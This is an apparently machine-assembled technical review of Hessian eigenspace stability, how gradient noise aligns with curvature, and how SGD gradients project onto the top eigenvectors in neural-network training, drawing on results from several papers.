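The researchers also varied the dimension of the subspace in the fully connected network and the ResNet-18. The average overlap was roughly constant up to nine dimensions and fell steadily from ten onward. Nine is one less than the number of classes, which matches the K − 1 outlier eigenvalues that some classifiers with K classes have. If nine directions never moved and all others became orthogonal to the original subspace, the overlap would be 0.9 for ten dimensions and 0.45 for twenty.

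### Overlap relative to the distance moved

Liao and Kyrillidis object that overlap depends on how far the weights have moved. If the third derivatives of the loss are bounded, H changes by at most a constant times the distance between two checkpoints, and by the Davis–Kahan theorem the drop in overlap is at most proportional to that distance squared. Over a fixed number of steps, a tenfold smaller learning rate moves the weights roughly a tenth as far, which lowers this bound about a hundredfold. An overlap near 1 may therefore be due more to a small learning rate than to a stable Hessian.

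A theorem in *From Low Rank Gradient Subspace Stabilization to Low-Rank Weights* (2024) uses the same reasoning to explain why the top eigenspace stabilizes. In the proof, the weight updates shrink so fast that their total length is finite, and the Hessian and its top eigenspace converge only because the weights do.

To separate the two effects, Liao and Kyrillidis divide by the distance moved:

instability = √(1 − overlap) / ‖θ′ − θ‖

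With an overlap of 0.99, the instability is 1 if the weights moved a distance of 0.1, and 0.1 if they moved a distance of 1. But the numerator of the instability never exceeds 1, so a long enough move yields a low instability even if the two subspaces are orthogonal. Liao and Kyrillidis therefore call a subspace stable only if its overlap is high and its instability is low.

The experiments used three networks trained on subsets of 5,000 or 10,000 images. They compared successive checkpoints 100 or 300 steps apart, with subspaces of 5, 9, 10, 15 and 20 dimensions.

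| Network | Overlap between checkpoints | Instability |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | Near 1 for every k | Consistently low only for k = 9 |
| Two-layer convolutional, CIFAR-10 | Near 1 except for k = 5 | Consistently low only for k = 9 |
| Three-layer convolutional with batch normalization, CIFAR-10 | Near 1 | Does not settle |

Overlap alone would have made almost all of these subspaces look stable. Liao and Kyrillidis suggest that five dimensions are too few because eigenvectors rotate across the boundary between the fifth and sixth, and that ten or more include unstable directions.

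The batch-normalized network's spectrum lacks a clear gap, so the Davis–Kahan theorem only weakly limits how far its top subspace can rotate. Besides lacking batch normalization, the other convolutional network was shallower and trained for 12,000 steps instead of 6,000. Batch normalization also complicates the measure, because it makes the network's output insensitive to the overall size of the preceding weights. The distance in the denominator therefore depends on a scale that hardly affects the function the network computes.

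The objection is weaker against the 2018 measurements than against comparisons of neighboring checkpoints. Gur-Ari and colleagues compared steps far apart and trained their fully connected network with a learning rate of 0.1, ten times the rate Liao and Kyrillidis used. The next ten directions also changed rapidly, which shows that the weights had moved far enough to rotate a less stable subspace.

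Liao and Kyrillidis attribute the stability to the centered class gradients, which span almost the same subspace as the top eigenvectors in the first two networks. Under gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps), the average gradient of class c changes at the rate −H_c g, where H_c is the Hessian for that class's examples. Only the part of this change that points out of the subspace can rotate the subspace, and it rotates less when the class gradients are long and point in clearly different directions.

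Low curvature in the bulk limits the outward part. For example, if the largest curvature outside the subspace is 1% of the sharpness and no class has negative curvature, then multiplying any unit vector by H produces an outward component of at most 20% of the sharpness. The theorem's bound on the turning per unit of time depends on g, so a shrinking gradient lowers the bound, just as a small learning rate raises the overlap. But the outward part of H relative to H doesn't depend on g, and it was also small in both stable networks after the initial period.

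### Indirect evidence from a language model

Meterez and colleagues tested how long a frozen Gauss-Newton matrix remains useful in a 168-million-parameter language model, though they did not measure subspace overlap. Starting from a checkpoint, they trained on a quadratic that kept this matrix fixed and compared the resulting loss on the true model with the original run's loss. They counted the prediction as accurate while its error was at most 10% of the true decrease in loss since the checkpoint.

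At batch size 64, the quadratic stayed accurate for 8.4% of the training budget when started from the 90% checkpoint and for 5.2% from the 80% checkpoint. From every checkpoint up to 60%, it stayed accurate for 0.3% or less. The quadratic also matched late training better than early training when the learning rate was constant and the weights were averaged, so learning-rate decay does not fully explain the difference.

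Freezing G also freezes its eigenvectors, so a prediction that stays accurate for a long time suggests that the real eigenvectors did not turn in ways that mattered much for the loss. A prediction that fails early is harder to interpret, because the eigenvalues may have changed instead, or the loss may have stopped being quadratic in the network's outputs. At batch size 1 from the 80% checkpoint, keeping the exact cross-entropy loss and linearizing only the network extended the accurate period from 5.5% to 9.0%, so part of the quadratic's error came from approximating the loss function.

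### Rotation of individual eigenvectors

Gur-Ari and colleagues noted that individual eigenvectors within the top subspace sometimes rotated quickly and sometimes seemed nearly fixed. In *Taming Curvature*, Ramasinghe, Thalaiyasingam and colleagues (2026) computed the exact top eigenvector of a four-layer transformer's Hessian at every training step and found that it typically turned by less than 0.1 radians (5.7 degrees) from one step to the next, with rare larger jumps.

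Because these turns are small, power iteration can start from the previous step's eigenvector and needs only about five Hessian-vector products to track the sharpness. The eigenvector can still change a lot over many steps. If it turned by 0.1 radians per step in a fresh random direction each time, its cosine with the starting direction would fall to 0.5 after about 140 steps and to 0.1 after about 460.

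One cause of rotation is a learning rate above the stability limit. In the two-weight loss L = (θ₁θ₂)², which Wang and Roberts (2024) study in *Can Stability be Detrimental?*, unstable steps turn the top eigenvector away from the axis of the sharper parameter, θ₁, and stable steps turn it back. At the starting point (−0.1, 10), the Hessian has rows (200, −4) and (−4, 0.02), so the top eigenvector lies 0.02 radians from the θ₁ axis and the largest stable learning rate is about 0.01. One step at 0.013 moves θ₁ to 0.16 and increases the angle to 0.032 radians, while one step at 0.0095 from the same point moves θ₁ to 0.09 and reduces the angle to 0.018 radians.

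A fully connected network trained on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, behaved similarly. During spikes in the loss, its top three Hessian eigenvectors rotated smoothly away from their earlier directions. When Wang and Roberts cut the learning rate to a fifth in the middle of a spike, the rotation immediately reversed. When they let the spike end on its own, the individual eigenvectors stayed changed, but the subspace they spanned remained similar.

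### Displacement under SGD, SAM and Adam

Marjankowska, Modugno and Barucca (2026) tracked individual eigenvectors over 100,000 training steps in *Characterizing Optimizer-Dependent Training Dynamics Through Hessian Eigenvector Displacement and Localization*. They trained a fully connected network with about 90,000 parameters on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, using batches of 128 and five random initializations. The optimizers were SGD, Adam and SAM (sharpness-aware minimization), which takes its gradient at a nearby point of higher loss to steer toward flatter regions. About every 100 steps, they computed the top three eigenvectors of the full-data Hessian.

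Their displacement is the squared distance between an eigenvector's earlier and later versions, divided by p. Since v and −v are the same eigenvector, they choose the sign that makes the distance smaller, so

displacement = (2/p)(1 − |cosine|)

The baseline is the mean absolute cosine between the top eigenvectors of 100 untrained networks with different random weights. On MNIST it was 0.052, about twenty times the value for two random directions in a space of this size. The networks share a little structure because they have the same architecture and data.

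Early in training, the displacement depended mainly on the time elapsed between the two measurements. Later, the eigenvector changed more slowly the longer training had run, a pattern physicists call aging in glasses. Under SGD, displacement leveled off below the baseline, so the leading eigenvector retained some of its earlier direction. Under Adam it leveled off close to the baseline. Under SAM it fell in between, with slow but persistent drift. The contrast between SGD and Adam held across learning rates and mini-batch sizes, although it was weaker on Fashion-MNIST. With full-batch training, SGD's displacement did not stay below the baseline.

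The results for Adam do not establish that the top subspace moved. An eigenvector that rotated at random within a fixed ten-dimensional subspace would have a mean absolute cosine of about 0.26 with its earlier direction, which gives 78% of the baseline displacement. Marjankowska and colleagues also track eigenvectors by rank, so if the two largest eigenvalues cross, the leading eigenvector appears to jump by 90 degrees even though the plane spanned by the two eigenvectors is unchanged. Under Adam on MNIST, the gaps between the top eigenvalues sometimes fell below 0.001, which makes both crossings and fast rotation more likely. Measuring subspace overlap in the same runs would show whether the subspace itself moved.

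### Concentration on a few parameters

The same study measured how many parameters the leading eigenvector involves, using the inverse participation ratio, which is the sum of the fourth powers of a unit vector's entries. The ratio is 1/n for a vector spread equally over n entries. It settled near 0.1 under Adam, equivalent to about ten equal entries, and near 0.0001 under SGD, equivalent to about 10,000. SAM's ratio was slightly higher than SGD's.

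The ratio converts only roughly to a number of parameters, since a vector with 32% of its squared length on one parameter and the rest spread over thousands also has a ratio of about 0.1. Still, the ratios differ a thousandfold between the optimizers, and neighboring eigenvectors had similar ratios in the one run per optimizer where Marjankowska and colleagues examined fifteen of them. The ratio also followed a steady trend while the eigenvectors turned, so under Adam the leading direction kept changing but remained concentrated.

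The concentration weakened or disappeared with full-batch training and with small learning rates. The concentration may occur because Adam takes smaller steps in parameters with large gradients, which lets it tolerate high curvature there. Marjankowska and colleagues computed eigenvectors of H, not of the preconditioned Hessian, so their measurements do not test this explanation.

### A proof for two simple models

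*Spectral alignment of stochastic gradient descent for high-dimensional classification tasks* (Ben Arous, Gheissari and colleagues, 2023) proves that SGD's weights move into the outlier subspace in two models. The theorems are about the weights' position, not the gradient. They measure alignment as the length of the weights' projection onto the subspace divided by the length of the full weight vector, without squaring, so an alignment of 0.95 corresponds to a top share of 0.90.

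The first model is a softmax classifier without hidden layers. Its data form k Gaussian clusters in d dimensions, one per class, with linearly independent centers. SGD uses a fresh example at each step, a learning rate of order 1/d and a small penalty on the size of the weights. After a number of steps proportional to d, each class's weight vector lies almost entirely in the span of the top k eigenvectors of its own block of the Hessian. The part outside this span shrinks as the clusters become tighter.

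The outlier subspace stays almost still throughout training because the cluster centers dominate the Hessian blocks, and the data fix those centers. Each block is a weighted average of the inputs' outer products, and each input is a cluster center plus noise. Each gradient is a multiple of an input, so the weights also accumulate the centers, while the penalty erases the weights' random starting values. Individual eigenvalues within the subspace can still change. When the centers are orthogonal and the classes equally common, the eigenvalue for a block's own class separates from the other k − 1.

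In the second model, two clusters centered at μ and −μ belong to one class, and two centered at ν and −ν belong to the other. No straight boundary separates the classes, so the network needs a hidden layer. In a two-layer ReLU network, each hidden unit's incoming weights align with the top two eigenvectors of their own Hessian block, which lie close to the fixed plane spanned by μ and ν. The output weights align with the top four eigenvectors of their own block. The subspace spanned by these four eigenvectors depends on how the hidden units respond to the four cluster centers, so it changes as the first layer learns. In a wide network, the four corresponding outlier eigenvalues separate from the bulk only during training.

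SGD sometimes ends in a poor classifier that can't distinguish some of the clusters. When this happens, fewer than four outliers emerge in the output layer, and the weights align with the smaller subspace spanned by their eigenvectors. Strong alignment therefore doesn't show that training has succeeded, but Ben Arous and colleagues suggest that the number of outliers might help decide when to stop training.

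The proofs assume Gaussian noise, a fixed number of classes and a dimension that tends to infinity. They treat blocks of the Hessian separately, mainly on test data, with an extension to training data for the first model. Under these conditions, the data keep the top subspace fixed in one case, while in another it has to form as the network learns.

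## Whether gradient noise concentrates along the top eigenvectors

In the small networks researchers have examined, the noise covariance C has nearly the same top eigenvectors as the Hessian H, and the noise is larger along directions with more curvature. Most of the noise could still lie outside the top subspace, because a network has so many flat directions that a little noise along each can add up.

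### Three claims about alignment

Papers that call the noise "aligned" with the Hessian may mean any of these:

- C and H have the same eigenvectors.
- The noise variance is larger along eigenvectors with larger eigenvalues.
- Most of the noise variance lies in the top subspace.

The gradient noise covariance C can share eigenvectors with the Hessian H without the noise being larger in sharper directions, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose H has eigenvalues 10 and 1. If the noise variance is 1 along the sharp eigenvector and 5 along the flat one, with no covariance between them, C and H share their eigenvectors, but the flat direction is noisier. If the variances are instead 5 and 1, with a covariance of 2, the sharp direction is noisier, but C's eigenvectors are rotated 22.5 degrees from H's.

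The share of the noise in the top subspace also depends on how many flat directions there are. If the noise variance Cᵢᵢ along eigenvector i is proportional to λᵢ^γ for some exponent γ, this share is the sum of λᵢ^γ over the top k eigenvalues divided by the sum over all of them. An example is a spectrum with ten eigenvalues of 10 and 100,000 eigenvalues of 0.001.

| γ | Noise along the top ten | Noise along the other 100,000 | Top share |
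|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100,000 | 0.01% |
| 0.5 | 32 | 3,162 | 1% |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 1.5 | 316 | 3.2 | 99% |
| 2 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 99.99% |

These percentages come from an invented spectrum, not a real network, but they show how strongly the top share depends on γ. In every row below the first, C and H have the same eigenvectors and the noise is larger where the curvature is larger, yet the top share ranges from 1% to almost 100% across those rows.

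Common measures of alignment are insensitive to the bulk. For example, the cosine similarity between C and H, with each matrix treated as a long vector, depends on squared eigenvalues, so tiny eigenvalues barely affect it. In the example with γ = 1, making the noise variance ten times larger along every flat direction would cut the top eigenvectors' share of the variance from 50% to 9%, but would lower the cosine only from 1 to 0.996.

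Measures based on the loss have the same limitation. *A Theoretical Analysis of Noise Geometry in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Wang and Wu, 2023) starts from the fact that noise adds (η²/2) Σᵢ λᵢCᵢᵢ to the expected loss at each step, a sum that multiplies the noise along each direction by the curvature there. With γ = 1, the top ten directions in the example have half of the noise but cause 99.99% of this increase.

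### The argument that C is proportional to H

For cross-entropy, the standard argument chains three approximations near a minimum:

C ≈ (1/B) × empirical Fisher matrix ≈ (1/B) × Fisher matrix ≈ (1/B) × H

Replacing C with the empirical Fisher matrix drops the term ggᵀ. If ‖g‖² is 1% of the mean squared length of the per-example gradients, this changes the total variance by 1%. The factor 1/B assumes that the examples in a batch are drawn independently, but most training uses each example once per pass through the data. Kühn and Rosenow (2023) calculate in *Correlated Noise in Epoch-Based Stochastic Gradient Descent* that sampling this way multiplies the covariance by 1 − B/N, which is 0.997 for batches of 128 from 50,000 examples. This factor rescales the whole matrix, so the eigenvectors and the top share stay the same.

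**From the empirical Fisher matrix to the Fisher matrix.** Zhang and colleagues object mainly to this step. If the network assigns probability q_y to an example's label y, the Hessian of that example's loss is

∇²(−log q_y) = (∇log q_y)(∇log q_y)ᵀ − ∇²q_y / q_y

Averaging over the training set gives H on the left and the empirical Fisher matrix minus a residual on the right. The residual would be zero if the labels were random draws from the network's own predictions. Label y would then occur with probability q_y, which cancels the denominator, and the average over labels would be Σ ∇²q_y. The probabilities sum to 1, so this sum is the second derivative of a constant, which is zero.

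Training labels are fixed, however, so the predictions would match them only if the network gave every correct label a probability of exactly 1. A softmax cannot do this with finite weights. In the limit of infinite weights, every per-example gradient vanishes, leaving no noise to compare with the curvature.

A two-class classifier shows what happens at finite weights. A training example whose correct label has probability q contributes q(1 − q) to the curvature along its gradient direction and (1 − q)² to the noise. If q were the same for all examples, C would still be proportional to G, with a constant that shrank as the network became more confident. But if examples with q = 0.9 affect only one direction in parameter space, and examples with q = 0.99 affect only another, the curvature is about nine times larger along the first direction and the noise variance is a hundred times larger.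 In this case, the noise grows roughly as the square of the curvature.

**From the Fisher matrix to H.** The Fisher matrix equals G here, so replacing it with H ignores the remainder. This matters little for a classifier's outlier eigenvalues but can matter a lot for the bulk. The gradient noise covariance cannot be exactly proportional to H when H has a negative eigenvalue, because a variance cannot be negative.

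Early measurements supported the conclusion despite these gaps. According to Kühn and Rosenow, Thomas and colleagues showed theoretically that even a slight mismatch between predictions and labels can break the relation, but they measured a high cosine similarity between C and H in several image classifiers. Xie and colleagues compared the entries of the two matrices in the Hessian's eigenbasis, also for an image classifier, and found a close match within the range of values they plotted. Both results are good evidence about the sharp directions, but neither establishes how much noise lies in the bulk.

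### Squared error and the units of the constant

Multiplying the loss by a factor multiplies H by that factor and C by its square, so a constant of proportionality between them must have units of loss. Zhang and colleagues take this to rule out a strict linear relation, but C could still be proportional to H with a constant that depends on the loss. In the Fisher argument, the constant is 1 because the loss uses natural logarithms. With the loss in bits, it would be 1.44.

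For squared error, the constant can be the loss itself. The gradient for example i is (fᵢ − yᵢ)∇fᵢ, so the average outer product of the gradients is the average of (fᵢ − yᵢ)² ∇fᵢ∇fᵢᵀ. If the size of the errors is unrelated to the vectors ∇fᵢ, this is the mean squared error times G. The mean squared error is twice the loss, so

C ≈ (2L/B) G

Wang and Wu attribute this approximation to Mori and colleagues (2022). They regard it as too crude for the whole matrix, but prove that it predicts the noise along individual directions to within about a factor of two for models that are linear in their inputs, including deep linear networks. The result holds for every direction and every setting of the parameters, regardless of the number of parameters. It assumes Gaussian inputs and a number of training examples that grows roughly as the square of the input dimension.

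On CIFAR-10, the ratio of noise to curvature also stayed within a limited range in two four-layer networks, one convolutional and one fully connected, though it fluctuated more than in linear regression. In the larger ResNet-38 and VGG-13, the noise still tended to follow the curvature, but the ratio was much larger. The approximation is therefore less reliable for the kind of network people use in practice.

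The number of classes also affects alignment. In *The alignment property of SGD noise and how it helps select flat minima*, Wu, Wang and Su (2022) trained VGG networks on only two of CIFAR-10's classes and measured an alignment factor between C and the Fisher matrix close to 1, the value for complete alignment. The factor was significantly lower with all ten classes. They don't explain why the alignment was nearly perfect with two. One possible reason is that a two-class problem produces only one or two outliers, so C and H need to share very few directions to have a high alignment factor.

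### C in the Hessian's eigenbasis

Zhang and colleagues tested directly whether C and H share eigenvectors. They trained a convolutional network on 20,000 CIFAR-10 images with cross-entropy until it classified all of them correctly. They computed C and H for one fully connected layer with 2,560 weights, and wrote C in the basis of H's top 100 eigenvectors. If the two matrices had the same eigenvectors, every entry off the diagonal would be zero. The diagonal dominated, but there were also sizable entries in the top rows and leftmost columns, forming a pattern like an arrowhead.

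They divided each entry Cᵢⱼ by √(CᵢᵢCⱼⱼ) to get the correlation between the noise along two eigenvectors of H. The average absolute correlation off the diagonal was 0.066. As a baseline, they rotated C at random, which keeps its eigenvalues but destroys any relation to H, and got an average of about 0.2. The baseline is this low because C has about 20 dominant eigenvalues, so two unrelated directions have a typical correlation of about 0.8/√20, or 0.18. The measured correlations are about a third of the baseline, so C and H share their top eigenvectors approximately but not exactly.

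A more familiar test, based on the commutator CH − HC, gave a misleading answer. The commutator is zero exactly when the symmetric matrices C and H have a common set of eigenvectors. Zhang and colleagues divided its size by the sizes of C and H, and found that the result could be larger for the real C than for a randomly rotated one. This happens because each entry of the commutator in H's eigenbasis is (λⱼ − λᵢ)Cᵢⱼ, so each entry of C is multiplied by the difference between two eigenvalues. That difference is large for the arrowhead's remaining entries, which connect the sharpest directions to much flatter ones.

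For example, suppose H has one nonzero eigenvalue in 100 dimensions, and all the noise lies along a single direction. If that direction has 90% of its squared length along the top eigenvector, the relative commutator is 0.42. If it has only 1%, as a random direction would on average, the relative commutator is 0.14. The random direction gets the better, lower score because it lies almost entirely in the 99 flat dimensions, where every direction is an eigenvector of H. Zhang and colleagues therefore also compared the average size of the off-diagonal entries with that of the diagonal ones, without weighting by eigenvalue differences. On this measure, the real C was much closer to diagonal than the rotated one.

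### Why the noise can grow faster than the curvature

In place of the Fisher argument, Zhang and colleagues offer a derivation that works for any loss. It starts by swapping one training example for a similar one of the same class, which changes a layer's input from a to a + Δa. If W is the layer's weight matrix, the same change in the layer's output would result from keeping the input at a and adding

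ΔW = (WΔa)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

to the weights. The difference between two examples is thus equivalent to a small displacement of the weights. The Hessian h of a single example's loss turns this displacement into a change in the gradient. If the displacements are equally large in all directions on average, the covariance of these changes is proportional to the average of h²:

C ∝ average of h², while H = average of h

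Squaring gives extra weight to the examples with the most curvature, so the noise can differ between eigenvectors with the same eigenvalue. Suppose every example has curvature 1 along one eigenvector, while along another, 1% of the examples have curvature 100 and the rest have none. Both eigenvectors of H have eigenvalue 1, but the mean squared curvatures are 1 and 100, so the noise variance is 100 times larger along the second.

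If no example has negative curvature, the mean squared curvature is at least the square of the mean curvature and at most the mean times the largest curvature. The noise variance therefore lies between a multiple of λᵢ² and a multiple of λᵢ. A power law that holds over a wide range of eigenvalues must have an exponent between 1 and 2. Over a limited range, a fitted exponent can fall slightly outside these bounds.

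Zhang and colleagues fitted the exponent for small networks on two datasets. These are the results with ten classes, averaged over four runs:

| Network | γ with squared error | γ with cross-entropy | Top share in the invented spectrum, at the cross-entropy γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.96 | 1.14 | 78% |
| Convolutional, MNIST | 0.98 | 1.31 | 95% |
| Fully connected, CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 1.51 | 99% |
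| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 1.01 | 1.08 | 68% |

With three or six classes, the exponents were between 0.99 and 1.12 for squared error and between 1.08 and 1.43 for cross-entropy. For cross-entropy, the exponents predicted from the average of h² were within 0.05 of the measured ones. The fitted exponents were between 1 and 2 well before training converged.

The last column only shows what these differences in γ would mean if the power law extended to the whole spectrum. Each fit uses the 800 to 1,500 sharpest directions of a single layer with about 2,500 weights. Zhang and colleagues left out the flattest directions for numerical stability, but together those directions could account for a large share of the noise.

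A whole network also has no single exponent. In a fully connected network with four hidden layers, γ decreased with each layer toward the output. With the layers combined, the points no longer followed one power law, although the average of h² still predicted the noise accurately. Batch size and learning rate also changed the exponent.

To find out why the two losses differ, Zhang and colleagues altered the per-example Hessians. Each has one dominant eigenvalue, and shrinking all the others by several orders of magnitude hardly changed C or H. They then replaced the dominant eigenvalues with their average, so that every example with substantial curvature had the same amount. This made little difference for squared error, but for cross-entropy it lowered the exponent toward 1. So with cross-entropy, the examples with the most curvature also have their sharpest direction closest to the top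 eigenvectors of H, and they raise the noise along those eigenvectors more than the curvature.

The researchers do not know why the two losses differ in this way. They applied squared error to the softmax probabilities instead of the raw outputs, so the exponents near 1 may not carry over to ordinary regression.

### Overlap between the top subspaces of C and H

The top subspaces of C and H can coincide even where their individual eigenvectors differ. Liao and Kyrillidis report consistently near-perfect overlap between the subspaces spanned by the top nine eigenvectors of C and of H during training in their three small classifiers. In the two networks without batch normalization, C also had a clear group of nine outliers. Its top nine directions were the most stable during training, as were H's.

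The labels can explain this match even if C is not proportional to H. The noise covariance splits exactly into a between-class part and a within-class part. The between-class part comes from random variation in how many examples of each class a batch contains. A batch of 100 might contain 14 cats instead of the expected 10, which shifts its gradient toward the average gradient for cats. The between-class part lies in the span of the centered class gradients, which nearly coincides with H's top subspace in the two networks without batch normalization.

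The derivation by Zhang and colleagues omits this source of noise because it assumes that every batch contains the same number of examples from each class. It still predicts the measured exponents, which suggests that variation within classes also follows the curvature. The two accounts therefore describe different parts of the noise, and both parts seem to be larger along sharp directions.

Even a perfect overlap does not determine the top share. If the top k eigenvectors of C and H span the same subspace, the top share equals the sum of C's k largest eigenvalues divided by its trace, and the remaining eigenvalues can still make up much of that trace. Given the top eigenvectors of H, one could measure the share directly by subtracting the full gradient from each per-example gradient, projecting the differences onto the top subspace, and dividing the total squared length of the projections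 by that of the differences. This takes one pass over the per-example gradients and doesn't require C's eigenvectors. Published studies have mostly reported alignment or overlap instead.

A small transformer showed a weaker match than these classifiers. Liu, Zhou and Zhao (2026), in *Rethinking Bregman Divergences in Kronecker-Factored Optimizers*, trained a two-layer model with squared error on 1,000 examples from SST-2, a dataset for classifying the sentiment of sentences. They compared the top five eigenvectors of C and H separately for the three matrices that compute the queries, keys and values in the second layer's attention. They report the square root of the overlap, so these are the squared values:

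| Matrix | Overlap at step 100 | Overlap at step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Query | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Key | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Value | 0.80 | 0.73 |

Each matrix has 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights, so two random five-dimensional subspaces would have an overlap of about 0.001. The measured overlaps are hundreds of times larger, but between a fifth and almost half of the squared length lies outside the other subspace. This may be partly because Liu and colleagues did not subtract the full gradient before computing their covariance, so the full gradient could account for one of the five directions.

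For the eigenvectors ranked 180 to 200, the overlap was only about 0.01, roughly twice the chance level. Liu and colleagues conclude that the lower part of C's spectrum is an unreliable guide to curvature. However, they estimated C from only 200 mini-batch gradients, so their estimate has at most 200 nonzero eigenvalues, and the last of its eigenvectors depend mostly on which batches were sampled. A low overlap would therefore be expected there even if the true C and H matched well.

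### Language models

For language models, there seems to be no published measurement of how much of the gradient noise lies along the top Hessian eigenvectors. The closest evidence is about the gradient's singular vectors. *Accelerating LLM Pre-Training through Flat-Direction Dynamics Enhancement* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared the gradient of each weight matrix with that matrix's block of the Hessian in a language model with 120 million parameters. Each gradient is itself a matrix, and its top 50 or 100 right singular vectors are directions in the space of the layer's inputs. Throughout training on about 10 billion tokens, the space of weight changes that act only on those directions contained most of the space spanned by the block's top 200 Hessian eigenvectors. The corresponding test with directions in the layer's output space worked well only for some matrices.

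This is a much looser match than an overlap between two top subspaces. In a 768 × 768 matrix, the changes that act on 100 input directions form a space of 76,800 dimensions, or 13% of the total, and the test only checks whether 200 eigenvectors fit inside it. The test also uses the gradient as a whole, so it does not isolate the noise. Kühn and Rosenow mention an older comparison, by a different Zhang and colleagues, of noise and curvature along a set of sharp and flat directions. The two matched closely for a convolutional network and reasonably well for a transformer.

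The Fisher argument may apply better to text than to image classification. The same words can continue in several ways, so the next token is partly random. A model could match the true frequencies of the possible continuations without giving any token a probability of 1, and the residual in Zhang and colleagues' formula would then average out to zero on fresh text. Real models match these frequencies only approximately, and the later step that approximates the Fisher matrix by H would still leave out the remainder.

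*When and How SignSGD Outperforms SGD* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) relies on random labels in a similar way. Its theory of optimizers that use only the sign of each gradient entry assumes that C is proportional to H. In its regression model, the labels contain random noise independent of the inputs. The covariance of a single example's gradient is then comparable to H times the sum of the excess loss and the label-noise variance, and this sum stays nearly constant once the label noise dominates. The theory also captured how batch size affects the loss curves of real language models, but this tests the assumption about C only indirectly.

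The value of γ matters especially for language models because their spectra have long tails. If γ = 1, the top eigenvectors' share of the noise equals their eigenvalues' share of the trace. In the simplified power-law spectra for the 168-million-parameter model, the share for the top 8,192 eigenvectors was about 40% with the power-law exponent fitted to G and 3% with the one fitted to H. With γ = 1.5, these shares would rise to more than 98% and 43%, so even that value would not guarantee that most of the noise lies in the top subspace.

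## How the full gradient projects onto the top eigenvectors, and which part reduces the loss

In small classifiers trained with SGD, nearly all of the full gradient's squared length lies along the top Hessian eigenvectors. Yet the loss stops falling when updates are restricted to these directions, and it falls about as fast as with ordinary SGD when they are removed from the updates. Much of this is due to mini-batch noise, which keeps the weights slightly displaced along the top eigenvectors, where the curvature is so high that even a small displacement produces a large gradient.

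### A top share close to 1

Gur-Ari and colleagues trained three ten-class networks with plain SGD, but computed the gradient and the Hessian on the whole training set. In each network, the share of the gradient in the top ten eigenvectors started small and rose to nearly 1 early in training. For a random direction in the fully connected network, which has about 90,000 parameters, the expected share is about 0.0001. Within the top subspace, the gradient was not concentrated on particular eigenvectors.

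To cover more cases, they used the cosine between g and Hg, which takes one Hessian-vector product to compute. If the bulk had no curvature, Hg would lie entirely in the top subspace, and the squared cosine would be a lower bound on the top share, ‖g_top‖²/‖g‖².

| Case | Mean cosine late in the run | Lowest possible top share with a flat bulk |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, no hidden layers | 0.96 | 0.92 |
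| MNIST, fully connected, batches of 256 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| MNIST, fully connected, random labels | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional, random labels | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional, dropout and batch normalization | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional, Adam | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| Regression on a noisy sine curve | 0.99 | 0.98 |

The true shares could be higher. Gur-Ari and colleagues estimate a cosine of 0.87 for a random vector inside a large top subspace with evenly spaced eigenvalues, so even the lowest values in the table are compatible with a gradient that lies entirely in the top subspace. But the bulk eigenvalues are not exactly zero, and the cosine is also 1 for a gradient along any single eigenvector, including one with an eigenvalue near zero. A high cosine is therefore weaker evidence that the gradient lies in the top subspace than a measured top share.

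From these results they inferred that learning may happen mostly in the top subspace. To first order, a step of −ηg changes the loss by −η‖g‖², and a step of −ηg_top changes it by almost as much if g_top makes up most of g. They noted that this argument assumes the linear approximation is valid.

### Training with only one part of the update

Song, Ahn and Yun (2025), in *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?*, tested the inference directly. They used three small networks, squared error as the loss and batches of 50 examples:

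| Network | Data | Directions removed or kept | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-layer fully connected, 200 wide | 5,000 MNIST images | 10 | 0.01 |
| Three-layer convolutional, 32 wide | 5,000 CIFAR-10 images | 10 | 0.001 |
| Two-layer transformer, 64 wide | 1,000 SST-2 sentences | 2 | 0.001 |

Each run began with ordinary SGD. Once a moving average of the unsquared ratio ‖g_top‖/‖g‖ passed 0.95, which corresponds to a top share of about 0.90, the researchers projected every later update onto either the top or the bulk subspace. They recomputed the top eigenvectors at every step.

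Top-only updates stopped reducing the loss, which slowly rose in the long run, while bulk-only updates reduced it about as fast as SGD. At the switch, training accuracy was only 53% for the convolutional network and 69% for the transformer, so training had not finished when top-only updates failed. They also failed with cross-entropy loss, and in a VGG11 and a small ResNet. In a preliminary run on the full MNIST dataset, test accuracy followed the same pattern as the training loss.

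The switching rule used the full gradient, but the updates used mini-batch gradients. Mini-batch noise can have a much smaller share of its squared length along the top eigenvectors, so bulk-only SGD did not necessarily discard 90% of each update's squared length. The result for top-only updates doesn't depend on this.

*Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD* (2026) repeats the comparison for Local SGD, in which several workers train their own copies of a network and periodically average them. Projecting the averaged step onto the top subspace made the loss stall or diverge, while training with the step projected onto the bulk subspace matched normal training and was sometimes slightly faster.

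### How small amounts of noise produce the alignment

When Song and colleagues switched the fully connected network from SGD to full-batch gradient descent at step 20,000, the gradient's top share dropped almost immediately from near 1 to near 0. When they switched another run from full-batch descent to SGD, it jumped to near 1. The loss and the top eigenvalues changed smoothly through both switches. The weights also followed similar paths under the two methods, staying close together relative to the distance each had traveled.

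Smaller batches increased the gradient's alignment with the top subspace, as did adding Gaussian noise to full-batch updates. The added noise was equally strong in all directions, so this alignment can occur without noise that is concentrated in the top subspace.

Song and colleagues reproduce these effects with two parameters and the loss L = ½(1000x² + y²), whose curvatures are 1000 and 1. As in the earlier example with these curvatures, full-batch descent from (1, 1) soon uses up the slope in the sharp direction, and the flat direction then dominates the gradient. For SGD, each step uses either L + 100xy or L − 100xy, chosen at random, with a learning rate of 0.0001. This adds a random displacement of ±0.01y to x at every step, so x never settles at zero. At the point (0.01, 0.5), for example:

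| | Sharp direction, x | Flat direction, y |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Gradient component | 10 | 0.5 |
| Share of the gradient's squared length | 99.75% | 0.25% |
| Loss left to remove | 0.05 | 0.125 |
| Share of the remaining loss | 29% | 71% |

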